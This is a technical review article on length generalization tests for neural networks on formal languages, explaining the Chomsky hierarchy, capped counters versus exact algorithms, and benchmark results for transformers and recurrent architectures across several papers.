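# Length generalization tests on formal languages: telling exact algorithms from learned heuristics

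## Why longer strings can separate a rule from an imitation of it

In a length generalization test, researchers train a neural network on short strings of symbols, then measure how often it answers correctly on strings longer than any in the training set. The strings come from a formal language, which is a set of strings over a finite alphabet with an exact rule for membership. Examples are the set of all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s and the set of all balanced sequences of brackets. Because the rule is exact, a string of any length has a correct answer, and a short program can label as many examples as the experimenter wants. The training range is the span of lengths in the training set, and length generalization is correct behaviour beyond that range.

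Researchers run these tests mostly to find out how a network gets its answers. A network that has learned to count brackets should keep counting correctly as strings get longer, while one that relies on a pattern found only in short strings should eventually make mistakes. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) describes length generalization as a sign that a model has learned an underlying algorithm rather than a set of length-dependent heuristics. This inference is weaker than it looks, as a small example with brackets shows.

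### Formal languages and the machines that recognize them

Formal language theory sorts languages by the memory a machine needs to recognize them, that is, to accept every string in the language and reject all others. The simplest machine, the finite automaton, has a fixed number of states. It reads the string one symbol at a time, and its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. Two states are enough for parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. Each 1 switches the automaton to the other state, and each 0 leaves the state unchanged.

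No finite automaton can recognize $a^n b^n$, the language of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, because the automaton has finitely many states and the number of a's has no upper limit. Merrill (2021) explains in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* that adding a counter solves this. The machine adds one for each a, subtracts one for each b, and accepts if the count ends at zero and no a came after a b. Balanced brackets of a single kind need nearly the same procedure, but the count must also never drop below zero.

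Counting is no longer enough when there are two kinds of bracket. A machine with one counter for round brackets and another for square ones accepts the string ([)], which has the right number of each bracket but nests them wrongly. To catch the error, the machine needs a stack, a memory in which it can add or remove items only at the top. It adds each opening bracket to the stack and, at each closing bracket, removes the top one and checks that the two match. Merrill explains that counters fail because the number of combinations of values they can hold grows only polynomially with the length of the string, while the number of sequences of open brackets the machine may have to store grows exponentially.

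The Chomsky hierarchy, based on the linguist Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s, arranges languages in four nested levels. The examples below come from *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022).

| Level | Machine | Memory besides its states | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | None | Some 0s followed by some 1s |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton | A stack | Palindromes |
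| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | A tape of limited length | Any word written twice in a row |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | An unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that halt |

Counters do not fit neatly into this scheme. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that machines with a few counters can recognize $a^n b^n$, which is context-free, and $a^n b^n c^n$, which is context-sensitive, but cannot recognize palindromes.

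All of these distinctions depend on the strings having no maximum length. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) note in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that a length limit makes every language finite, and many classes of language then become the same, since a finite automaton can in effect store the whole list of strings. Merrill also points out that for any finite sample of labelled strings, one can build an automaton from a tree of prefixes that reproduces every label but is of no use on new strings. Testing on held-out short strings rules out that kind of memorization, but not a method with a fixed amount of memory that happens to be enough for short strings.

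### What a transformer computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture that most of these tests now examine. A transformer turns each token (here, each symbol) into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately.

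A head derives three vectors from every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To compute its output at position $i$, it first gives each position $j$ a score, the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by the square root of $d$, the length of those vectors. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

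$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The head outputs a weighted average rather than a sum. If all the scores are equal, each of $n$ tokens gets weight $1/n$, and the head, which we call an averaging head, computes proportions rather than counts. If one score is far above the rest, nearly all the weight goes to that token, and the head, which we call a sharp head, in effect retrieves it. The gap between the scores must be larger when more tokens share the weight, so a head that is sharp on short strings may not stay sharp on long ones.

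Many transformers also have a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. Those positions then get zero weight, so the output at position $i$ depends only on positions 1 to $i$. The model can get information about order from this mask or from positional encoding, which is added to indicate each token's position. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) note in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* that a transformer with neither is insensitive to order. Such a transformer could not tell () from )(. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sines and cosines of the position number to each token's vector. Learned vectors did about as well on translation, but they preferred sines and cosines partly because these might work on longer sequences than those in training.

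Bhattamishra and colleagues show how a network that only takes averages can count brackets. An opening bracket has the value +1 and a closing bracket −1. The keys are all zero, so the scores are equal, and under a causal mask the head's output at position $i$ is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets so far, divided by $i$. After (() the output is one third. This is the current nesting depth divided by the current length, and the division doesn't change whether the depth is negative or zero. (The full construction also stores the negative of this number, because the feed-forward step that follows keeps only positive values.) The string is balanced if the depth is never negative and ends at zero. Nothing in the procedure specifies a maximum length or depth.

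### A counter that stops at 20

Suppose the training set consists of balanced and unbalanced bracket strings of up to 40 symbols. A balanced string of 40 symbols has 20 opening brackets, so its nesting never goes deeper than 20. Consider two procedures for checking balance. One counts the unclosed brackets. The other does the same, except that its count cannot go above 20, so an opening bracket read at 20 leaves the count unchanged. Both reject a string if the count would ever fall below zero, and accept it only if the count finishes at zero.

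The two procedures give the same answer on every string up to length 40. Their counts can differ only after the string has 21 unclosed brackets, and by then at most 19 symbols remain, too few to bring either count back to zero, so both correctly reject the string. A network could train on all of the roughly two trillion bracket strings in this range, and nothing in the data would favour the true count over the capped one.

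A string of 21 opening brackets followed by 21 closing ones is balanced. The true count rises to 21 and returns to zero, so it accepts the string. The capped count stops at 20, reaches zero one bracket too soon, and rejects it. This is the shortest balanced string that the capped count gets wrong. It also wrongly accepts a string one symbol shorter, with 21 opening brackets followed by 20 closing ones, so a test that includes unbalanced strings of odd length can catch the error at length 41.

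An experimenter who tested a few thousand random balanced strings of length 42 would almost certainly record perfect accuracy, because the capped counter is wrong on exactly one of the about 24 billion balanced strings of that length. The maximum nesting depth of random balanced strings grows roughly with the square root of their length, and its average does not pass 20 until the strings are around 300 symbols long.

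The true count is an exact algorithm, meaning that it gives the right answer at every length. The capped count is a heuristic, a rule that gives right answers at the training lengths but not at every length. This heuristic is still a precisely defined finite automaton, with 21 states for the values 0 to 20 and one more for rejection. It recognizes a regular language, while the language of balanced brackets with no limit on depth is not regular.

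A third possibility is an imprecise implementation, in which the network learns the right rule but carries it out with numerical signals that degrade as strings grow. Weiss and colleagues found this in a small LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. They trained it to recognize $a^n b^n$ with $n$ up to 100, and it generalized well up to $n = 256$. After that it began to reject $a^n b^n$ and to accept strings with one b too many. When they plotted its internal state on 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, a string it misclassified, the counting was still clearly visible. But the gates controlling the updates did not fully open or close, so an a might add 0.99 to the count and a b subtract only 0.98, and these small errors accumulated.

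They also trained a GRU, a related network whose state values stay between −1 and 1. By their analysis, a GRU can learn to count up to a bound seen in training but not well beyond it, so it is well suited to implementing a capped counter. But the one they trained miscounted well inside the training range, accepting strings with an extra b from $n = 39$ on.

The distinction between an exact algorithm and a heuristic holds even if, strictly speaking, no physical device can run an exact algorithm because its memory is finite. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, raise a similar worry about experiments on people and animals: proofs that rely on infinity are technically irrelevant to finite brains working in finite time. The transformer construction is limited too, because one unclosed bracket in a string of length $i$ produces a signal of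 size $1/i$, which any fixed number format eventually rounds to zero. Bhattamishra and colleagues put the limit at a length exponential in the number of bits. More precision raises that limit but can't move the cap at 20, which comes from the rule itself. This difference lies inside the network, so a drifting counter and a heuristic can look the same from their answers alone.

### Inferring a mechanism from failure and from success

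A network that executed an exact algorithm correctly would be right at every length, so one error on a longer string rules this out, assuming the label is correct. The error could still come from either a heuristic or an imprecise implementation of the algorithm, and it does not identify which heuristic. For example, three different rules wrongly reject 21 opening brackets followed by 21 closing ones: the capped counter, an automaton that rejects as soon as the depth reaches 21, and a rule that counts properly but rejects anything longer than 40 symbols. All three are right on every string in the training range. Testing other strings distinguishes them. Only the capped counter accepts 21 opening brackets followed by 20 closing ones, and only the length rule rejects an opening and closing pair repeated 21 times.

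Success is harder to interpret, because a counter with a high enough cap would pass a test of any maximum length. A counter with its cap at $c$ is right on every string up to length $2c$, so a network that passes a complete test up to length 200 can't be a counter capped at 20 but could be one capped at 100. The same problem arose with the LSTM, which Weiss and colleagues also scored on 1,000 random strings built from values of $n$ up to 200, twice the training maximum. It got all of them right, so that test alone would not have revealed the drift that appeared past 256.

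A high cap is unlikely because of an assumption about training rather than because of the test results. Delétang and colleagues illustrate the general point with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations, so choosing one requires an assumption that the data do not supply. Here the natural assumption is that training tends to find rules that are simple, or at least suggested by the data. A cap of 20 has an obvious source in training strings of length 40, but a cap of 5,000 has no such source and would need about 5,000 states as a finite automaton. This seems a good reason to take success at length 10,000 seriously, though it is an argument from plausibility.

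For some kinds of network, the argument can be turned into a proof. Henry and colleagues show that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision and no positional encoding agree on all strings up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. That length depends on the transformers' size, the number format and the alphabet. Such transformers behave like automata that never return to a state once they have left it, so any difference between two of them must appear on a string no longer than the longest path through the states. The result doesn't cover bracket counting, where the count goes up and comes back down.

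The guarantee disappears once counting is allowed. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) studies C-RASP, a small programming language of counting and comparing that corresponds closely to transformers whose attention has more numerical precision. Two C-RASP programs that define different languages must disagree on some finite string, but no algorithm can compute from a limit on program size how long that string might be. This is true even for programs with only two nested levels of counting, which a bracket checker needs. An experimenter who knew the size of the program inside a network and could test every string up to any chosen length would still have no general method for working out what length to stop at.

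## Benchmarks across the Chomsky hierarchy

### From counting networks to a common benchmark

Researchers trained recurrent networks on counting languages long before transformers existed. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (Ackerman and Cybenko, 2020) dates this work to the early 1990s, when some networks already had an external stack. In 2001, Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that LSTMs could learn simple context-sensitive languages such as $a^n b^n c^n$. Delétang and colleagues call such results very limited because the networks generalized only to lengths close to those in training.

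Proofs from the 1990s that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine assume unlimited numerical precision and running time. Ackerman and Cybenko report that, with realistic limits on both, simple recurrent networks and GRUs recognize only regular languages, while LSTMs can also keep counters. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs in 2020 and found that transformers fit this scheme less well. They had trouble with some regular languages that a small automaton recognizes, yet did well on some counter languages, including those whose strings mix several kinds of brackets and where each kind only has to balance separately.

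Most of these studies tested one architecture on a few languages, and each study used its own training set-up, so their results were hard to compare. In 2022, Delétang and colleagues ran the same tests on a range of architectures.

### Fifteen tasks and five architectures

"Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy" covers 20,910 models trained on 15 tasks. The five main architectures were a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, a transformer and two RNNs with added memory. The Stack-RNN can push an item onto a stack, pop the top one or leave the stack unchanged. The Tape-RNN writes to a row of cells and can move left or right along it or jump by exactly the length of the input. Both networks blend their actions, for example 90% push and 10% pop, because gradient training needs quantities that change smoothly.

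The models trained for a million steps on freshly sampled strings of 1 to 40 symbols, and the test strings had 41 to 500 symbols. The score is the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths, for the best of ten random initializations. A score of at least 90% counts as success.

In each task, the network produces an output string rather than a yes-or-no answer about whether a string belongs to a language. Delétang and colleagues chose this format because there is no general way to construct a finite set of strings outside a language that is sufficient for training a classifier. A task's level in the hierarchy is therefore the level of the machine needed to compute the output. In Reverse String, for example, any binary string can be an input or an output, but reversing it requires a stack. After the input, the network receives one blank placeholder for each symbol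 of the answer and fills them in.

| Task | Level | Input | Output | Memory that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 000110 | even | Two states |
| Modular Arithmetic with brackets | Context-free | −(1−2)·(4−3·(−2)) | 0 | Five states and a stack |
| Duplicate String | Context-sensitive | abaab | abaababaab | A tape |
| Bucket Sort | Context-sensitive | 421302214 | 011222344 | Five counters |

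The arithmetic is modulo 5, so only the remainder after division by 5 matters. The example works out to 10, which leaves 0. Five states can hold the running value, and the stack stores the interrupted calculation whenever a bracket opens. A single stack doesn't help with duplication because it returns the symbols in reverse order. Counters suffice for sorting, even though the task is at the context-sensitive level, because sorting needs only the number of times each symbol occurs.

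### The scores

These are the scores of Delétang and colleagues in percent. Chance is 20% where each output symbol has five possible values and 50% elsewhere.

| Task | Chance | RNN | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular** | | | | | | |
| Even Pairs | 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Modular Arithmetic, no brackets | 20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.2 |
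| Parity | 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Cycle Navigation | 20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.9 |
| **Context-free** | | | | | | |
| Stack Manipulation | 50 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 57.5 |
| Reverse String | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
| Modular Arithmetic with brackets | 20 | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 |
| Solve Equation | 20 | 51.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 25.7 |
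| **Context-sensitive** | | | | | | |
| Duplicate String | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Missing Duplicate | 50 | 52.3 | 54.3 | 55.2 | 100.0 | 56.4 |
| Odds First | 50 | 51.0 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Binary Addition | 50 | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3 |
| Binary Multiplication | 50 | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Square Root | 50 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 57.8 | 52.4 |
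| Bucket Sort | 20 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

The recurrent networks' results mostly follow the hierarchy. The simple RNN succeeds only on the regular tasks. With a stack, it also solves three of the four context-free tasks, and with a tape, it also solves four context-sensitive ones. The LSTM scores 99.3% on sorting, which is consistent with its known ability to count.

No architecture succeeds on Solve Equation, Binary Multiplication or Square Root. In Solve Equation, the network has to find the value of an unknown. The right-hand side comes last, so a machine reading from left to right must track all five candidate values at once. In multiplication, the number of steps grows with the square of the length, and none of these networks perform that many.

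The Tape-RNN has a built-in action that jumps exactly one input length along the tape, which is very nearly the operation that duplication requires. Its success on Duplicate String therefore shows that training can find the right sequence of tape actions when the useful ones are available, but not that training found duplication unaided.

### What the successful networks do inside

High scores up to length 500 do not rule out the capped counters described in the previous section, so Delétang and colleagues also looked at the networks' internal states. When they plotted a projection of the simple RNN's state on parity, the points fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the running answer and the last symbol read, although two would be enough for the task. The researchers suggest that the network also tracks whether the number of 0s is even, but that would not obviously sort the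 states by last symbol. Perhaps each symbol leaves a trace in the state. Either way, a four-state automaton of this kind gives exact answers at every length.

The Stack-RNN never pushes to its stack during parity, as one would expect if the RNN solves the task alone. On Reverse String, it pushes until the first blank arrives and then pops until the end. On bracketed arithmetic, it follows the textbook procedure, pushing the latest result when a bracket opens, leaving the stack alone while it reads numbers and operators, and popping when the bracket closes. The Tape-RNN is harder to interpret, but on Duplicate String it writes the input onto the tape, uses the jump to write a second copy, waits, and then reads out the result.

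These action patterns are better evidence for an exact algorithm than the scores are, because a lookup table or a capped rule would not be expected to produce them. However, the evidence covers only selected networks on selected tasks, and nobody extracted the automata. Delétang and colleagues say that they therefore cannot strictly claim generalization to arbitrary lengths. Accuracy also declined slightly with length on some tasks they count as solved. They attribute this to accumulating numerical errors, so those networks are imprecise implementations.

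The range of training lengths also mattered. Stack-RNNs trained on Reverse String with strings shorter than 10 symbols failed on longer ones, while those trained on a wider range of lengths succeeded. The suggested explanation is that a network can memorize a small set of short strings, while a larger set pushes it towards learning the general rule.

### Why transformers do not line up with the hierarchy

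The transformer scores above 90% on only two tasks, one from the table's lowest level (Even Pairs, regular) and one from its highest (Bucket Sort, context-sensitive). It scores 52.0% on parity, although a two-state machine can solve that task.

The hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory that a machine needs if it reads one symbol at a time. In a transformer, each layer gives every position access to the whole string, and the number of layers stays the same however long the string is. Whether a weighted average can deliver the answer seems to matter more than a task's rank. Sorting depends only on how often each symbol occurs. The Even Pairs task is to decide whether the pairs ab and ba together occur an even number of times, which is true exactly when the first and last symbols match. Parity, like sorting, depends only on a count, but a single extra 1 reverses the answer at any length.

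A transformer partly succeeds on Cycle Navigation. The input is a series of moves around a circle of five places (stay, forward or back), and the output is the final place. Delétang and colleagues examined the attention weights and found averaging heads, which give the network the frequency of each move. Differences between these frequencies shrink as strings grow. At length 20, the last layer's activations formed five clear clusters, one for each answer, but on longer strings the clusters moved towards the centre and merged. This looks like an imprecise implementation, but the network may also be using a heuristic, because the later layers have to convert a difference of counts into a remainder and may have learned to do so only for counts below 40.

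On most of the other tasks, they suspect that the failures come from the positional encoding, which beyond position 40 takes values the models did not see in training. On Reverse String, the first-layer activations at length 50 still resembled those at length 40, but at length 150 they were completely different. Making the transformers larger did not help either. Nearly a third of the 20,910 models were transformers with 5 to 25 layers, trained for up to ten million steps, and none got above 52.0% on parity.

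All these scores come from a non-autoregressive transformer encoder. It has no causal mask, receives the input and the blanks together, and fills in every blank at once. Language models usually generate one symbol at a time and take each output as part of the next input. When Delétang and colleagues trained transformers that way, the score on Duplicate String rose from 52.8% to 100.0%, so the main experiment's finding that only the tape network can duplicate a string does not extend to transformers in general. The score on Binary Addition rose to 69.0%, and the score on Bucket Sort fell to 40.4%.

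Reverse String stayed near chance at 53.5%, perhaps because the copying distance grows with each output symbol. In duplication, each output symbol copies the one a fixed distance back, equal to the length of the input. In reversal, the first output symbol copies the one just before it, the second copies from three places back, the third from five, and so on, until the distances exceed any in training.

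### Newer architectures on the regular tasks

Many later papers shorten the test. They train on lengths 3 to 40 and test on 40 to 256, as *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) did. They often report a normalized accuracy, which *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) defines so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 100:

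$$\text{normalized} = 100 \times \frac{\text{raw} - \text{chance}}{100 - \text{chance}}$$

The transformer's 52.0% on parity becomes 4.0 on this scale. The difference is easy to miss when one compares tables from different papers.

*xLSTM* (2024) ran eleven models on formal language tasks, including Llama, Mamba and several versions of RWKV. On the hardest tasks no model reached even 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Since then much of the work has gone into linear recurrent networks, which carry a state along the string like an LSTM but update it in a simpler way that computers can run in parallel. In Mamba-2, one of these, the update is

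$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \text{input}_t, \qquad 0 < \alpha_t < 1$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ depends on the current symbol, but it can only shrink the old state. Parity becomes easy if the factor can be negative. The model starts with a state of 1 and multiplies it by −1 at every 1 and by +1 at every 0, so the final sign gives the parity.

Mamba-3 gets the same effect by letting each symbol rotate the state. Half a turn flips the sign, and a fifth of a turn lets it count modulo 5. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model solves parity and arithmetic without brackets and comes close on arithmetic with brackets, while Mamba-2 fails on all three. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) reports normalized scores of 100.0 on parity and 95.68 on arithmetic without brackets for Mamba-3, against 3.91 and 36.76 for Mamba-2. With a fixed rotation that ignored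 the current symbol, Mamba-3 scored 4.05 on parity. This comparison changes the rotation directly, so it ties the success to a specific mechanism, which a ranking of architectures can't do.

Other designs reach similar results. *DeltaProduct* (2025) applies several reflections to the state for each symbol (two reflections make a rotation) and improves most on arithmetic with brackets. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) reports success on parity and on arithmetic without brackets, but finds the bracketed version still difficult. *Extending SSMs with the Exponentially Weighted Signature* (2026) tests another linear recurrence, which scores at least 96.5% on each of the four regular tasks.

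*Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) tests a network, MLP-LDRU, that merges neighbouring symbols in pairs instead of reading them left to right. It then merges the results in pairs until one vector is left. Eight symbols take three rounds, and each doubling of the length adds one more. For parity, the network need only record whether each chunk has an odd or even number of 1s, and the order of merging makes no difference. The paper keeps the original test lengths of 41 to 500.

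| Model | Source | Test lengths | Even Pairs | Arithmetic, no brackets | Parity | Cycle Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-LDRU | Pert and colleagues | 41–500 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Exponentially weighted signature | *Extending SSMs with the Exponentially Weighted Signature* | 40–256 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Pert and colleagues | 41–500 | 52.2 | 76.5 | 53.4 | 25.8 |
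| Transformer (ALiBi encoding) | Pert and colleagues | 41–500 | 61.1 | 54.4 | 49.9 | 21.6 |

These are raw accuracies averaged over random seeds, so they are not directly comparable with the best-of-ten scores from 2022. The low parity score of Gated DeltaNet, a widely used linear recurrent network, is probably due to its configuration. Lahoti and colleagues used a variant that allows negative factors, and it matched Mamba-3 on parity.

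Even MLP-LDRU made errors on some regular languages outside the original suite. After training on lengths up to 40, it scored 96.0% on brackets with a maximum nesting depth of 12. Training on longer strings raised its weakest results to at least 99.9%. Pert and colleagues attribute these errors to the training data, since short strings contain too few of the combinations that the network must learn to merge.

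### The whole suite in 2026

He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, reran all fifteen tasks with a new kind of memory. A small recurrent network, the controller, moves three cyclic counters forward, back or to zero, and stores a record at every step. It can then retrieve the latest record stored when a counter was at a particular offset from its current value. To reverse a string, it moves a counter forward while reading and back while answering. The controller never receives the counters' values, so long strings do not present it with unfamiliar position numbers.

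The machine averages at least 99% on nine tasks. On five of them (Reverse String, Duplicate String, Stack Manipulation, Odds First and Binary Addition) no LSTM or transformer in their comparison succeeds. Judged by its best run, it passes 99% on ten tasks, and they are the same ten on which the Tape-RNN did so in 2022. The progress lies less in the list than in how precisely He and Wu can predict the machine's behaviour. If a counter has $L$ values, a reversal of more than $L$ symbols should start to retrieve the wrong records, which on random bits are right half the time:

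$$\text{accuracy}(n) = \frac{L + \tfrac{1}{2}(n - L)}{n} \qquad (n > L)$$

With $L = 210$ and a string of 420 symbols, this gives 75%. They swapped in counters of different sizes after training, and the measured accuracy stayed within 0.27 percentage points of the formula on average. With counters of about a million values, machines trained on strings of at most five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without error. That success is impressive, but the formula's correct prediction of the failures is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism. Outside this suite, *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) reports a network that learned addition at length 16 and made no errors at length 1,000,000.

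The same machine can also learn a heuristic. When He and Wu trained it on addition problems of at most 10 symbols, it answered those correctly but got none of 256 sums of 100-bit numbers right, and its accuracy beyond the twentieth bit was close to chance. Training on up to 20 symbols raised the share of correct sums to between 99.2% and 100%. The architecture was the same in both cases, so an architecture's benchmark score does not show which rule a particular trained network follows.

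Missing Duplicate can be solved with less memory than its context-sensitive label suggests. The input is a binary string written twice with one symbol hidden, and the network must supply that symbol. Finding the matching symbol in the other copy is a context-sensitive problem. But a string written twice always has an even number of 1s, so the hidden symbol is 1 exactly when the number of visible 1s is odd. He and Wu point out that tracking this parity takes only two states. This shortcut probably explains a result that surprised Delétang and colleagues, whose network with a nondeterministic stack solved the task perfectly even after they cut the stack to a single cell. He and Wu also use it to explain why the best published transformer scores 100%, but this is less convincing because the best transformer in the same comparison scores only 52.6% on the parity task. Their own machines scored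 between 98.6% and 100% on the long strings in all three runs. Removing the stored records left one run at 100% and dropped the other two to about 50%, so the runs had used at least two different methods.

Recurrent designs nearly saturate the benchmark's regular tasks, but standard transformers still fail parity. He and Wu also trained transformers, and 19 runs learned the lengths they were trained on, but none averaged above 99% accuracy up to length 500. One reversed strings of 40 symbols perfectly but was at chance by length 50. In their comparison, the best scores over the full test range are still the 2022 Stack-RNN's 96.1% on arithmetic with brackets and the LSTM's 67.8% on Solve Equation.

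Every network scores below 60% on Binary Multiplication and Square Root. No known procedure can do either task with this kind of memory in one step per symbol, so the low scores may reflect that limit more than a failure to learn. He and Wu wrote a multiplication program for their machine by hand. It was exact up to length 100 when given about $n^2/2$ extra steps, but scored at most 52.0% without them.

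## How scoring and test design change the verdict

In Delétang and colleagues' tests, the simple RNN and the LSTM solved Cycle Navigation perfectly. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) turned the same problem into a yes-or-no question, and its best RNN, LSTM and transformer all scored only 93%, which is much worse than it looks. The new format probably explains much of the difference.

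### One string in four formats

On a circle of places numbered 0 to 4, the moves right, right, stay, left, right (RRSLR for short) lead from place 0 to places 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2 in turn.

Delétang and colleagues test whether networks can map an input sequence to the correct output. In one task, the input is a series of moves on a cycle of five positions, numbered 0 to 4. The network reads RRSLR (right, right, stay, left, right) followed by a blank, which it has to fill with the final position. Starting from 0, the answer is 2. A random guess is right one time in five.

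In an accept-or-reject format, the proposed answer is part of the string. The language consists of all sequences of moves followed by the correct final place, so the network should accept RRSLR2 and reject RRSLR3. It should also reject R2RS, which isn't a sequence of moves followed by one digit. Butoi and colleagues prefer this format because the Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages by the machines that recognize them. They argue that input-to-output experiments test a similar hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well. Delétang and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable for their purposes because the same kinds of memory work for both.

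Two other formats require an output after every symbol. In next-symbol prediction, the network receives only strings from the language and predicts the set of symbols that may legally come next. A symbol $\sigma$ is legal after the prefix $x$ if the language contains $x\sigma s$ for at least one string $s$. In state prediction, the network outputs the state a finite automaton would be in.

| Read so far | Legal next symbols | Automaton's state |
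|---|---|---|
| R | R, L, S, 1 | Place 1 |
| RR | R, L, S, 2 | Place 2 |
| RRS | R, L, S, 2 | Place 2 |
| RRSL | R, L, S, 1 | Place 1 |
| RRSLR | R, L, S, 2 | Place 2 |
| RRSLR2 | End of string only | Finished |

Next-symbol prediction needs no strings from outside the language, yet a perfect predictor can still be used to recognize the language. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) points out that it is enough to check whether each symbol is in the set predicted just before it. The string must also end where the language allows. Predicting probabilities, as language models do, works less well here because the probabilities depend on the lengths in the training set. Delétang and colleagues give the example of palindromes over a and b. If the first symbol is a, the second must also be a in a two-symbol palindrome, but is equally likely to be a or b in a three-symbol one.

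Random guessing almost never succeeds when every step has labels. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) counts a prediction as correct only if every label on the string is right. With an alphabet of eight symbols, the string RRSLR2 has 63 yes-or-no labels, nine at each of seven points including the start. Coin flips would get them all right about once in nine quintillion attempts. However, a network that had learned the form of the strings and guessed only the place after each of the five moves would succeed once in 3,125 attempts.

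The extra labels can also add little information, even when there are many of them. Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade build a new language from any rule that accepts some binary strings of length $N$. For every binary string $u$ of length $N$, the new language contains $u$ followed by 1, and it contains $u$ followed by 0 only if the old rule accepts $u$. Both symbols are legal until $u$ is complete, so the labels up to that point are the same for every string. The only label that depends on the old rule is whether 0 may follow $u$. Getting all the labels right is therefore at least as hard as the original yes-or-no problem. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can solve that problem for finite automata in general.

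In Cycle Navigation, the labels reveal the current position because the one legal digit identifies it. A network trained on these labels learns the intermediate steps from them, so its success shows that it can carry out those steps but is weaker evidence that it would find them from final answers alone. However, when Butoi and colleagues added next-symbol prediction to accept-or-reject training, it was crucial for the simple RNN on Even Pairs but gave no consistent benefit across languages and architectures.

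### Wrong strings that look right

Accept-or-reject training needs strings from outside the language, and random strings are the easiest to produce. They are nearly useless for Cycle Navigation, because a random string of 40 symbols almost never consists of 39 moves followed by a digit, so a network could reject it by its form alone. The language Repeat 01, which contains 01, 0101, 010101 and so on, has the same problem. A network that read only the first ten symbols would reject all but about one in a thousand long random strings.

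Butoi and colleagues therefore use random strings for only half of their attempts to produce a negative example. For the other half, they take a string from the language and make a small random number of edits, with one edit the most likely. Each edit inserts, replaces or deletes one symbol. If the result is still in the language, they discard it and start again. This check is needed because, for example, deleting the S from RRSLR2 gives RRLR2, which is still in the language. The method works for any language with a sampler and a membership test, unless almost every string belongs to the language.

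Testing on the edited strings reveals errors that testing on random ones would miss. On Repeat 01 and on a language with two kinds of brackets nested at most three deep, the transformer did worst on strings one or two edits away from a correct one, even though such strings were common in training.

The edited strings also explain the 93% on Cycle Navigation. Many edits still break the form of the string, for example by putting a digit among the moves. Under the sampling rules for long strings, only about 7% of the test set has the right form but the wrong final place. A network that checked only the form would get everything else right and score about 93%, which is what the best network of each kind scored. Butoi and colleagues found that all three architectures had trouble with exactly these strings, and that larger models, more training data and more edited strings did not help. The score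 is what one would expect if the networks did not track the position at all on long strings.

On Even Pairs, the architectures rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks. In the experiments by Delétang and colleagues, recurrent networks averaged 100% and transformers 67.7%. In the accept-or-reject version by Butoi and colleagues, the transformer averaged 99%, the LSTM 83% and the simple RNN 60%. The format may not be the only cause, because Butoi and colleagues also gave their recurrent networks more layers and used a fixed set of 10,000 training strings, whereas the earlier experiments continually drew new ones.

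### What counts as a correct answer

Under the per-symbol scoring of Delétang and colleagues, a network that was perfect up to length 408 and guessed on all longer inputs would still reach their 90% threshold on a task where chance is 50%.

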